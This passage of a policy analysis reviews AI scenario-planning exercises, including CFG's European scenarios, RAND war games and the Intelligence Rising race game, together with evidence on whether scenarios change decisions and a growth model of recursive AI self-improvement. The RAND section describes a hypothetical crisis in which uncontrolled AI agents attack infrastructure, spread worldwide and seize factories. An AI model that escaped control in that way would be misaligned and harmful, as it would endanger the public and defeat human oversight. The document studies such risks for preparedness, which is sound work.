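CFG defined its nine parameters precisely. An international safety agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions join, including the United States, the EU and China. Large-scale misuse means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3 per cent in an election. A signpost requires officials who disagree about AI to agree on whether an event has happened, and with definitions this precise they could.

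Precise definitions can also help readers find mistakes in the filtering. CFG defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, and a narrow American lead as less than a year over the best Chinese developer. It treated a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead as incompatible without an international agreement, a rule that covers 64 of the 512 combinations. The two conflict if the front-runner is American, but not if it is Chinese, because the American lead would then be less than a year. Read literally, the rule excludes a world in which China leads clearly and no agreement exists, which a European planner might well want to consider.

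### How CFG used its experts

CFG invited experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. The invited experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November, and some sent further comments until April 2025. CFG borrowed parts of this process from the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their views after seeing the group's answers. CFG's own experts also debated the drafts.

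Expert criticism changed at least one scenario. In CFG's early draft, the arms race led to open conflict. Experts suggested that rival powers might instead act cautiously and remain divided for a long time, so CFG wrote both outcomes as endings. Finland's scenarios show no comparable change from its dialogues with the public.

CFG says it consulted 20 experts and names 18, three of them its own senior fellows. The 18 include Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the scenarios for Canada's security workshop, and two members of the team behind AI 2027, a detailed story of very rapid AI progress. These publications share advisers and authors, so a minister shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

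### What the method cannot do

CFG does not claim that others could simply repeat its method. It accepts that people judge plausibility differently, that it probably missed some perspectives, and that a month or two of change in AI can alter a projected path. It also left out most everyday disruption and effects on particular industries, so a health or transport department would have to add these itself.

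CFG decided against giving likelihoods for its scenarios, yet one of its main takeaways is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". That may be true, but the scenarios can't support it, because CFG excluded some futures for being less relevant to policy rather than for being improbable.

For each scenario, CFG estimated the computing power of the largest training run each year and AI's score on RE-Bench, a METR test of seven AI research tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting solution and 1 a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, and in the take-off scenario the score reaches 1.21 by the end of 2025. Anyone can compare these estimates with real results, so they are more useful for tracking AI progress than the verbal scales in Britain's scenarios. They are not evidence that the scenarios are right, because CFG derived them from the scenarios themselves.

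### A Draghi report for AGI

The proposal to the Commission's president appeared in December 2025. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and would change the balance of economic and military power. Europe would start from a weak position. They estimate that European companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders and that Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

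They want the president to commission an AGI Preparedness Report from a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing. The author would have a small expert team, about six months, and the freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions. The report would cover how Europe can gain economically from AGI without losing its sovereignty, how its institutions and societies can prepare, and how it can help keep the world stable.

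Negele and colleagues give three reasons for asking for another report, though doing so may seem a timid response to an emergency. First, if Europe acts hastily, it might spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and then find that the technology has moved on. Second, technical details can change which policies make sense. Third, AGI would affect defence, welfare and industry at the same time, so policies in all these fields should rest on shared assumptions. This last reason resembles the British case for a shared baseline, applied to the EU's institutions and 27 member states.

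Negele and colleagues take as their model the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Draghi had the backing of the Commission's president, a staff of 11 and the standing to engage heads of state. A year later, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of his 383 recommendations, or about 11 per cent. Negele and colleagues acknowledge this but think Draghi changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness. Mont Fleur's best-supported achievement was also a common vocabulary. That is useful, but it falls well short of the preparedness plan they say Europe needs.

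Their case for concentrating on early AGI is less convincing. They argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays valuable if progress slows, while preparing for slow progress would leave Europe exposed if it speeds up. This is plausible for hiring experts who monitor AI, but their own example of wasted data centres shows that it isn't true of all preparation. The report would also focus on immediate policy choices, each with a named owner and deadline, rather than long-term scenarios. This would give officials clearer instructions but might leave them with fewer futures to test those instructions against.

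Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. In February, the webinar *Is Europe Prepared for AGI?* (Shamir, Negele and colleagues, 2026) discussed how European policymakers might respond, but it was the researchers' own follow-up, not a reply from the Commission.

### Two turns in a crisis

RAND's "Day After" games start from a less hopeful view of advance planning. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises. They therefore put players in an invented crisis and record what the players wish they had prepared.

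A game usually has 10 to 16 players, lasts about two hours and requires no preparation. Its two turns are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the security games, players play cabinet-level officials who advise the president through the National Security Council. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

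The first turn of the Robot Insurgency game went roughly like this:

1. A specialist briefed the players on a cyber-attack on robots, vehicles and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.
2. The players asked about the evidence, which did not show who was responsible.
3. The facilitator, acting as national security adviser, led a discussion of the government's aims, its options and their consequences.
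4. The players recommended a response to the president, while a notetaker recorded the information, powers and plans they wanted.

The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. They recommended new actions, then looked back at their earlier advice. Some groups also discussed what could have prevented the crisis.

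In all four runs of this game, players wanted to know whether China was involved, because the responses they preferred for each possible attacker were incompatible. If China had attacked, they favoured a forceful response that would also deter or pre-empt action near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a coalition that included China. If the AI was acting alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China could therefore lead the president to threaten the country whose help she most needed.

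Players also looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber-defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

### The games in the 2026 reports

RAND has since published results from several other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games run between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, first through an influence campaign and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. They also realised that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

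RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They expected income tax revenue to shrink just as demand for public spending rose, a problem that also appears in Britain's Transformation Economy. They found no easy answer to competition with China, because fast adoption could worsen unrest at home and slow adoption could weaken the United States' economic and political position abroad.

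These counts can't be added to those in RAND's other reports, because the reports may cover some of the same games. RAND has also published findings from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. They used five scenarios, including Business and Civil Society, which is also one of the two in the economic report. Another RAND report covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios, some of which are probably among the 26. Rich Girven of RAND once counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, while RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

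Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players' definitions of AGI also affected their advice, because the definitions shaped how much time players thought they had. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Two departments with different definitions could therefore give a president opposite advice in the same crisis, which is a good reason to agree on definitions beforehand.

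### Forty-three games of an AI race

Unlike RAND's players, who work as one government, players in Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, compete and often cause the crisis themselves. Two teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI research capacity, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep some choices secret.

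The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Teams develop increasingly powerful AI until one or more can deploy a system with effects comparable to those of farming or the steam engine. A final roll usually helps determine whether the system is safe.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons from three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Government teams mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Some were still dealing with misinformation while companies automated jobs on a large scale. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together in only a few games, and they often broke the agreement.

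No team delayed its final system because of an imminent safety concern, even though facilitators offered this choice in almost every game and many players worked on AI risks or were training to do so. But a team on the last turn has little to gain from waiting because the game is about to end, whereas a real company that waited would still be in business the following year.

The rules also contributed to other results. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments regulated them or invested in foresight, so the rules partly caused governments to fall behind. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality so that players would think about rapid change, though they later found this pace surprisingly accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge such biases. The three facilitators had helped design the game and write the paper, and they had filled in record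 forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

### What players notice that readers may not

A scenario writer can have a government act without explaining how it does so. In CFG's Decentralised mayhem, a single sentence covers American authorities shutting down infected infrastructure at a cost of billions. RAND's players found a shutdown much harder. They did not know which robots and vehicles were most vulnerable, whether the government could switch them off, or how to coordinate with all the companies involved, some of them abroad. They had no list of the infrastructure most in need of protection, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

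The Societal Warfare games exposed similar gaps in authority. RAND recommended clarifying which agencies may act against a foreign influence campaign and naming a lead agency when a campaign crosses state borders. Readers of a written scenario could miss these gaps because they don't have to give orders.

Games can also keep players uncertain in a way that written scenarios rarely do. RAND's players had to recommend a response before they knew that AI agents were behind the attack. This showed them how much depends on fast attribution, and they asked for better ways to trace an AI agent's origin and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

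Players may also disagree about a decision that the writer of a scenario would make alone. In two runs of the Robot Insurgency game, players discussed what the government should ask the public to do. Some were willing to have civilians destroy dangerous machines, but others thought this could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

Findings about who has legal authority to act are especially useful because officials can check them. Even if the players behaved unrealistically, lawyers can establish whether anyone may order a company to disable its delivery robots. They may find that the power exists but the players did not know about it. This would still be useful to know if the players included the officials who would have to use that power.

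### Why players' choices are weak evidence

Many of the players in these games would not be making the decisions in a real crisis. The four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In one run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. The Societal Warfare games included law students. Unlike a real treasury secretary, a student playing the role has no department to protect and cannot lose a job over a bad decision.

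Intelligence Rising is even further from government. Its players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no separate category for government groups. Most players were American or European, and many were more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

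This matters for one of the facilitators' more surprising observations, that players representing China took AI safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. Participants in Canada's workshop, by contrast, saw no benefits in a Chinese superintelligence. Both exercises show what participants believe about China, which may differ from how its leaders would behave.

The number of players also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. People in a room influence one another, so 50 players in four groups are closer to four observations than to 50. RAND wrote both turns of the Robot Insurgency games in advance and prepared courses of action for the players to discuss. The players had just learned of a rogue AI, so it is not surprising that they wanted a means of counterattack.

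Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five sets of plans, from backup systems for food and finance to a back channel with China. RAND's players could support everything on the list because they had no spending limit, whereas participants in Britain's dialogue on AI skills had a fixed budget. The list therefore gives a government little help in deciding what to buy first.

Smith and colleagues suggest a better test, in which future games might give players a fast way to attribute the attack, or critical infrastructure made safer by earlier investment. RAND could then see whether players coped better. If it assigned the improvements to groups at random and ran enough games, it could start to tell which were worth the money.

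### Blunt outsiders and official readers

Outside authors can describe failures that officials would find awkward to publish. In CFG's story, European governments overlook warnings about open models because they find the models so useful. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe isn't adequately prepared for AGI. RAND reports that players feared AI companies could resist oversight and capture the political process. A Commission official who wrote any of this would be criticising the institution's own policies or its industry partners.

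Outsiders have more freedom than officials to explain how a government's own decisions might contribute to a disaster. Officials can also be blunt, as Finland's ministries were about Russia, but they may find it easier to describe a disaster that begins abroad.

Exercises run outside government also face their own pressures. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency games partly with donations, including from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Their money could still affect which crises researchers choose to study, and an official who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks may dismiss the work as advocacy.

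Negele and colleagues appear to think that outside work needs official backing to have much effect. They had already analysed Europe's position at length, yet their main recommendation was that the Commission's president order another report from someone more prominent. Such a report might combine an outsider's freedom with an official mandate, as Draghi's did, but after a year the EU had still not finished carrying out most of his recommendations.

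Games give officials another way to use outside work. RAND's players included serving officials, who could take what they had learned back to their departments without asking anyone to endorse a scenario. A ministry could also run a game with its own staff and lawyers, leaving out any parts it found implausible. Even if it thought a robot insurgency unlikely, it could use a game about one to find out who is allowed to switch off the robots.

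## Evidence on whether scenarios change decisions

The case for scenario planning is that scenarios improve the judgement of the people who use them, give a group common assumptions, and change what governments do. An exercise can achieve one of these without the others. For example, an official might leave a workshop with a much better sense of how AI could go wrong, but return to a department that has set its budget on the assumption that nothing will.

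Most experiments concern individual judgement, and most of their subjects were students. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) count 23 ways of building scenarios and note that researchers have tested few of them for effectiveness.

### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. A manager might be 90 per cent sure that next year's profit margin will fall between 4 and 6 per cent, even though results fall outside such ranges every other year. In experiments published in 1993, Schoemaker asked business students for confidence ranges on strategic questions they had chosen themselves, such as market share. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

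Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow. The experiments also had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question for longer.

Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group in 1996, and got the opposite result. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast social trends five decades ahead, including the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the results may conflict because the studies were designed differently, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. If familiarity is the reason, scenarios about transformative AI, which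 nobody has experienced, could make officials more confident when they should be less confident.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, such as preferring a policy that "saves 90 per cent of jobs" to one that "loses 10 per cent". Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, and people may rate their decisions higher after a more interesting exercise.

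In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business game had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who analysed several futures were better at switching, apparently because the exercise helped them believe in a new strategy. The size of the benefit depended on how well the players had done earlier. Being better at switching is closer to what governments want from scenarios than a wider confidence range is, but a player can drop a failing strategy without closing an agency or explaining the decision to parliament.

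The people who run an exercise can also introduce bias. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* summarises lab and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Giving participants real but one-sided views of the business environment beforehand could dramatically change how they saw the future and which scenarios they developed. A central team that opens its workshops with a talk by an AI company may therefore get different scenarios from one that opens with a talk by a trade union.

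### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more likely. Suppose a scenario has four steps: AI becomes able to do most office work, a few companies control it, employers automate suddenly, and consumer spending falls. If each step has a 70 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. A fifth step with a 90 per cent chance would reduce that to about 22 per cent.

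Adding details to a scenario can't make it more probable, but readers often feel that it does, because each detail helps to explain the next. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In a 1982 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability, although its scenario could happen only if a break did.

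Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, found that when experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100 per cent. They raised the probability of each possibility as they considered it in detail, but didn't lower the others enough. Someone who gives each of five mutually exclusive AI scenarios a 30 per cent chance makes the same mistake, because the total is 150 per cent.

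The most open-minded experts were especially likely to be persuaded by a good story. Tetlock called them foxes, because they draw on many ideas, and contrasted them with hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. According to Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by an outcome changed their views by about 59 per cent of the amount they should have, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. This willingness to reconsider normally made foxes better forecasters, but it also made them easier to persuade.

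Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another, since a vivid story makes overconfident people take a neglected future seriously. If a minister gives sudden mass unemployment a 1 per cent chance when 10 per cent would be reasonable, a story that raises her estimate to 12 per cent makes it more accurate. The same story would mislead a minister whose estimate was already 10 per cent, and a central team usually doesn't know what its minister's starting estimate is.

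Researchers disagree about whether the fallacy explains the effect of scenarios. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), replying to critics of their earlier paper, point out that Schoemaker's 1993 experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it were right, they argue, other kinds of scenario exercise should also change people's confidence, but Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change. Schoemaker objects that the two studies used different procedures. Derbyshire and colleagues have also run a controlled experiment on the question, but they don't claim that one study could settle it.

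### Three workshops on roads, railways and ports

Phadnis and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for governments because they studied practitioners rather than students. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, with participants including company executives, federal and state planners, and military officers. The participants assessed real investments chosen by the agencies over a 30-year horizon, and they knew that the host agency would use their assessments.

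Each workshop followed these steps:

1. A few days beforehand, participants said what the agency should do about each investment. In the first two workshops, they also said how confident they were.
2. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three or four scenarios at random, while keeping a similar mix of organisations in every group.
3. Each group of 10 to 15 people discussed its scenario. Members divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that future, and vetoed up to three as wasteful.
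4. Participants answered the original questions again.
5. After lunch, the groups presented their results to one another and looked for investments that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none.
6. Participants answered the questions a third time.

In a scenario exercise at a port that was considering 15 investments, participants changed 198 of 285 judgements in some way, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

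Working on a single scenario shifted participants' judgements of investments towards their group's view of how useful those investments were in that scenario. Of the changed judgements about investments the group found useful, 63 per cent became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. Of those about investments the group found wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Participants who had been certain at the start changed 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent for participants as a whole.

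In the third workshop, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. Before the exercise, 65 per cent of their recommendations were for the least flexible option, which committed the agency to specific projects. After the exercise, the share was 50 per cent, and support for one of the more flexible options had risen from 12 to 23 per cent.

The agencies wanted everyone's advice, so there was no control group. Some people would have changed their answers anyway after seeing the same questions three times. Random changes would not explain why opinions moved towards what suited each scenario, but group pressure might, since the group's votes determined which investments counted as useful. The statistical analysis of the third workshop also counted 351 recommendations as separate observations, although they came from only 27 people. The questionnaire identified which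 options were more flexible, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for.

Even with these weaknesses, the single-scenario result is a warning for national exercises. An official who spends a morning on the Take-Off scenario alone will probably come to prefer whatever works in it. GO-Science's suggested stress-test assigns each group to one scenario, so the session in which groups compare results is essential. The result is also a reason to worry that Britain's health department worked with only three of the five scenarios.

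### Do groups come to share assumptions?

Experts at the American workshops heard about every scenario used there, but Phadnis and colleagues did not report whether the experts' opinions converged. Researchers have mostly studied shared assumptions through interviews, observation and questionnaires.

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), written largely by RAND researchers, reviews 52 works that evaluate scenario planning. In one case it covers, two researchers observed a scenario project at the Netherlands' Institute for Spatial Research, where the team was supposed to agree on the two axes of its matrix. They found three contradictory interpretations of the axes. The project went ahead without agreement and produced several publications that treated the axes differently. Departments that receive only the finished text could disagree even more than the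 people who built the matrix.

In another study from the review, participants in a scenario project rated their own skills in strategic conversation before and afterwards. The ratings rose, but people can feel that they are communicating better without agreeing on anything. The results were more concrete at a Californian water agency, where workshops gave managers and other participants a better understanding of the challenge of climate change and changed their views on how to respond.

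None of this shows that scenarios bring the assumptions of separate departments closer together. The names of the Mont Fleur scenarios caught on, but the exercise's influence on economic policy is still contested, and people can use the scenario name "Icarus" while disagreeing about how much spending is reckless.

A government could cheaply test whether scenarios give officials a shared baseline. Before distributing the scenarios, it could ask officials in each department to estimate privately how many office jobs AI will eliminate by 2030, and how many would be lost if AI could do most remote work. It could ask both questions again six months later. If the scenarios have created a shared baseline, answers to the second question should be much closer together than before. Answers to the first may stay far apart because officials still disagree about which future is likely.

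### What governments do with scenarios

The European Environment Agency concluded that there was "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about scenarios. Its reviewers found only one empirical study of whether scenarios improve an organisation's performance. In that study, British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful companies may simply have more money and time for scenario planning. The reviewers also looked for research that followed organisations after a scenario exercise to check whether their strategies had held up better, and found none.

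Evidence from government was no stronger. After workshops with practitioners and policymakers, one group of researchers concluded that foresight had limited relevance to practical decisions. A comparison of four exercises on global environmental change found that people used climate scenarios mostly for further modelling and analysis, though the scenarios could also help frame public debate. Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro, who worked on the review at the agency, similarly found in a separate journal article that governments used scenarios mainly in the early stages of policymaking, to raise and frame issues, and much less to choose or carry out policies.

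A scenario exercise can also influence thinking and still miss a major shock. In 1999, two years before terrorists attacked New York and Washington, an American commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies. It found that all of them tended to extrapolate current worries and rarely explored developments that could produce startling change.

Scenarios can also fail when they identify threats for which decision-makers have no workable response. In research on companies, managers rejected scenarios of this kind. This could be a serious problem for scenario sets that include an uncontrollable superintelligence. Participants in Ottawa doubted whether planning for the Rogue ASI scenario would help. A team that wants ministers to consider such a future should probably include some decisions ministers could make before it arrives.

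Later work shows that scenarios are used more widely but does not prove that they help. A three-year project by the European Environment Agency (2011) examined how far foresight informed environmental policy in 12 EU countries and described several successful examples. Scenario studies are particularly well established in the Netherlands. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), published by PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, lists national water management and nature conservation among the policies that use them. Scenarios are easier to use in water planning than in AI policy, because a flood barrier lasts for decades and planners have to choose its height in advance.

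Schoemaker and Phadnis reported different effects on confidence, but both still favour scenario planning. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), they and their colleagues call it "critical for strategists" in times of radical uncertainty. The method can be worth using before anyone has proved its value, especially if the alternative is a single forecast that everyone distrusts. But weak evidence is a good reason to keep exercises fairly cheap and to measure what they achieve.

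### Conditions that seem to help

The best-supported condition for scenarios to change decisions is that their users help write them. The European review found that the main benefits, such as new awareness and a willingness to question existing policy, often come more from the process than from the published text. Collaboration between writers and users is especially valuable at the beginning and end of a project. Selection could explain part of this pattern, since officials who volunteer for workshops may already be willing to change their minds.

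Senior support also matters. The reviewers warn that scenarios can fail when important people do not back them or when they are poorly embedded in an organisation. Officials in Finnish ministries likewise neglected foresight if their leaders did not ask for it. Such support is harder to arrange in government than in business. A company's chief executive can commission scenarios and act on them, while national AI scenarios have to serve a dozen ministers with different aims.

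There is less research on the timing of scenarios, but officials cannot use them in a budget that ministers have already agreed. Finland's parliament therefore wants the next set about a year before an election.

The case for repeated cycles is also mostly untested. Phadnis and colleagues studied people who used scenarios once, and they note that continual use, as at Shell, might have a different effect. Nobody knows how long the effect of a one-day workshop lasts after an official returns to normal work. Repeating the exercise would at least help a government involve new officials and update old scenarios.

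The reviewers also describe proposals for a foresight centre and for independent watchdogs that report on how government responds to long-range forecasts. Finland's Committee for the Future is close to such a watchdog, whereas GO-Science can only encourage departments to use its AI scenarios.

These conditions come largely from case studies and the opinions of foresight practitioners, so it is hard to tell which ones matter most. GO-Science could learn more by choosing at random which departments receive its help first. If those departments changed more of their plans over the following year than the ones still waiting, that would be much better evidence than more success stories. With perhaps 20 departments the result would be imprecise, but a trial with 100 policy teams might be informative.

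### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Finnish MPs asked for estimates of likelihood, while GO-Science leaves them out of its scenarios. Forecasters have a strong objection that, without probabilities, each department can choose the scenario that suits it. If departments had to give probabilities, they would at least expose their disagreement, and events would eventually show whose estimates were better.

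Scenario planners reply that if scenarios were given probabilities, officials would plan only for the most likely one, even if it had just a 45 per cent chance. They also doubt that the probabilities would mean much. Derbyshire and colleagues distinguish a "small world", where people can list every possibility, from a "large world", where some possibilities are still unknown. Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, which is hard to ensure in a large world because nobody can list everything that might happen.

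That objection is strongest for distant and unfamiliar events. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that forecasting can work better over shorter periods, because fewer things can change. The subject also matters. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no such advantage in predicting changes to national borders. A government might therefore get useful probabilities for the supply of computing power in 2028, but much less useful ones for AI's effect on democracy in 2040.

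Weighting scenarios by probability is also technically difficult, because a detailed scenario has a tiny probability even if the world may well come to resemble it. The six uncertainties in the 2026 British set allow 9,375 combinations, counting only the three levels of capability GO-Science used. If all were equally likely, the five published combinations would together have a chance of about 0.05 per cent. Weights make sense only for broader groups of futures, such as those "closer to Slow Burn than to any of the other four", and these would need a definition of "closer".

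Climate researchers have also debated whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. According to the European Environment Agency's review, they concluded that probabilities may be useful when a few measurable quantities distinguish the scenarios and the users are numerous and diverse. Probabilities may be less useful when the scenarios are rich stories for a small group that the writers know. National AI scenarios fall between these cases, because they are rich stories for a large and varied audience. This suggests giving probabilities for some of the measurable events in the stories, but not for the stories themselves.

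### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

CFG estimated AI's scores on research tasks for each year but gave no probability that any of those scores would occur, so its set only partly combines scenarios with forecasts.

A fuller version would ask forecasters two kinds of question. Suppose a government wants to know whether the world is moving towards Transformation Economy or Augmented Growth. It could ask how likely it is that fewer than 60 per cent of office workers who lose their jobs in 2028 will find another within a year, and then how likely that result would be in each scenario. Forecasters might answer the second question with 80 per cent for Transformation Economy and 20 per cent for Augmented Growth.

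An official who considers only these two futures, and gives Transformation Economy a 25 per cent chance, starts with odds of 1 to 3. If fewer than 60 per cent of the workers find jobs, the official multiplies the odds by four (80 divided by 20), which gives 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent. If 60 per cent or more do, the odds fall to 1 to 12, or about 8 per cent. Officials who use this calculation can start from different figures, but they have to say in advance how much the result would change their minds.

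Tetlock and colleagues propose something similar for disputes between experts. Opposing schools of thought would negotiate bets on divisive questions and stake their reputations on them, and researchers would record whether the losers honoured the bets. Economists who expect AI mainly to assist workers could make such a bet with those who expect it to replace workers.

Departments can also avoid some arguments by working out the probability at which a policy becomes worthwhile. A scheme might cost £1 billion and save £8 billion in a future like Transformation Economy, but nothing otherwise. It would pay for itself on average if that future had more than a one-in-eight chance. If the Treasury put the chance at 15 per cent and the employment department put it at 40 per cent, both should support the scheme. If the Treasury put it at 5 per cent, the departments would know exactly what they disagreed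 about, and their forecasters could look for evidence to settle it.

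## Planning for a technology that speeds up its own development

A forecast about office jobs in 2028 helps a government only if the result arrives before the decisions that depend on it. Automating AI R&D could make AI change too fast for that, because better AI would speed up further improvements. Whether this process speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, a relationship economists describe with a short equation.

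### A model of the feedback

The model comes from a 1995 theory of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is AI capability, R is research effort, dA/dt is the speed at which capability improves, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster improvements come when more research happens at once, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as AI gets better. If β is 1, a fixed team of human researchers adds the same amount to A every year, so each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

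Now suppose that AI does the research, so that R grows in proportion to A. The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. With β still at 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. That is 0.87 times as long if r is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if r is 0.8. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months:

| r | Second doubling | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
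|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.6 months | 27 months | 54 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | 8 months |

Ten doublings, which make A about a thousand times larger, take nearly seven years if r is 0.8 and less than two if r is 1.2. In the faster case, the equation gives an infinite A after about 31 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing AI at some point before then, but it can't be used to work out when.

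The second doubling differs by only about a month between the slowest and fastest cases, so a planner with imperfect measurements could easily confuse the two cases in the first year.

### Chips, experiments and other limits

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so it leaves out computing power and the time that experiments take. A company with a million AI researchers still has to test their ideas on a limited number of chips, and some tests are long training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra AI researchers will mostly wait for experiments to run. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need, and a company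 that earns more from better AI can buy more chips.

People could be another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of AI progress. Progress lets a given stock of chips do more AI work, and it reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. In the paper's model, the weaker effect determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Ten times as many AI systems doing research would achieve little if a human still had to choose every experiment.

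Progress could also accelerate and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some parts of AI development. For example, if the software that runs calculations on a chip is already 50 per cent efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. After that, progress depends on the parts that AI did not speed up.

The economists also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might get much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing faster code, without improving as much at running a hospital. Progress in AI research could then accelerate while most of the economy changed little. That future would affect an employment ministry and an intelligence agency very differently, and none of the five 2026 British scenarios describes it.

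### How large is r?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. They use threefold a year for both, which puts r at about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress they collect would change the answer. If research effort triples each year, algorithms that improve 2.5-fold a year imply an r of about 0.8, and algorithms that improve tenfold imply 2.1. The estimates measure somewhat different things, and most rely on poor data about models trained since 2024. A planner should treat r as unknown, within a range that includes values both below and above 1.

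The simple model also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to AI capability, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues test this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Given their other estimates, progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips only if each extra ECI point raised research effort by at least 15 per cent.

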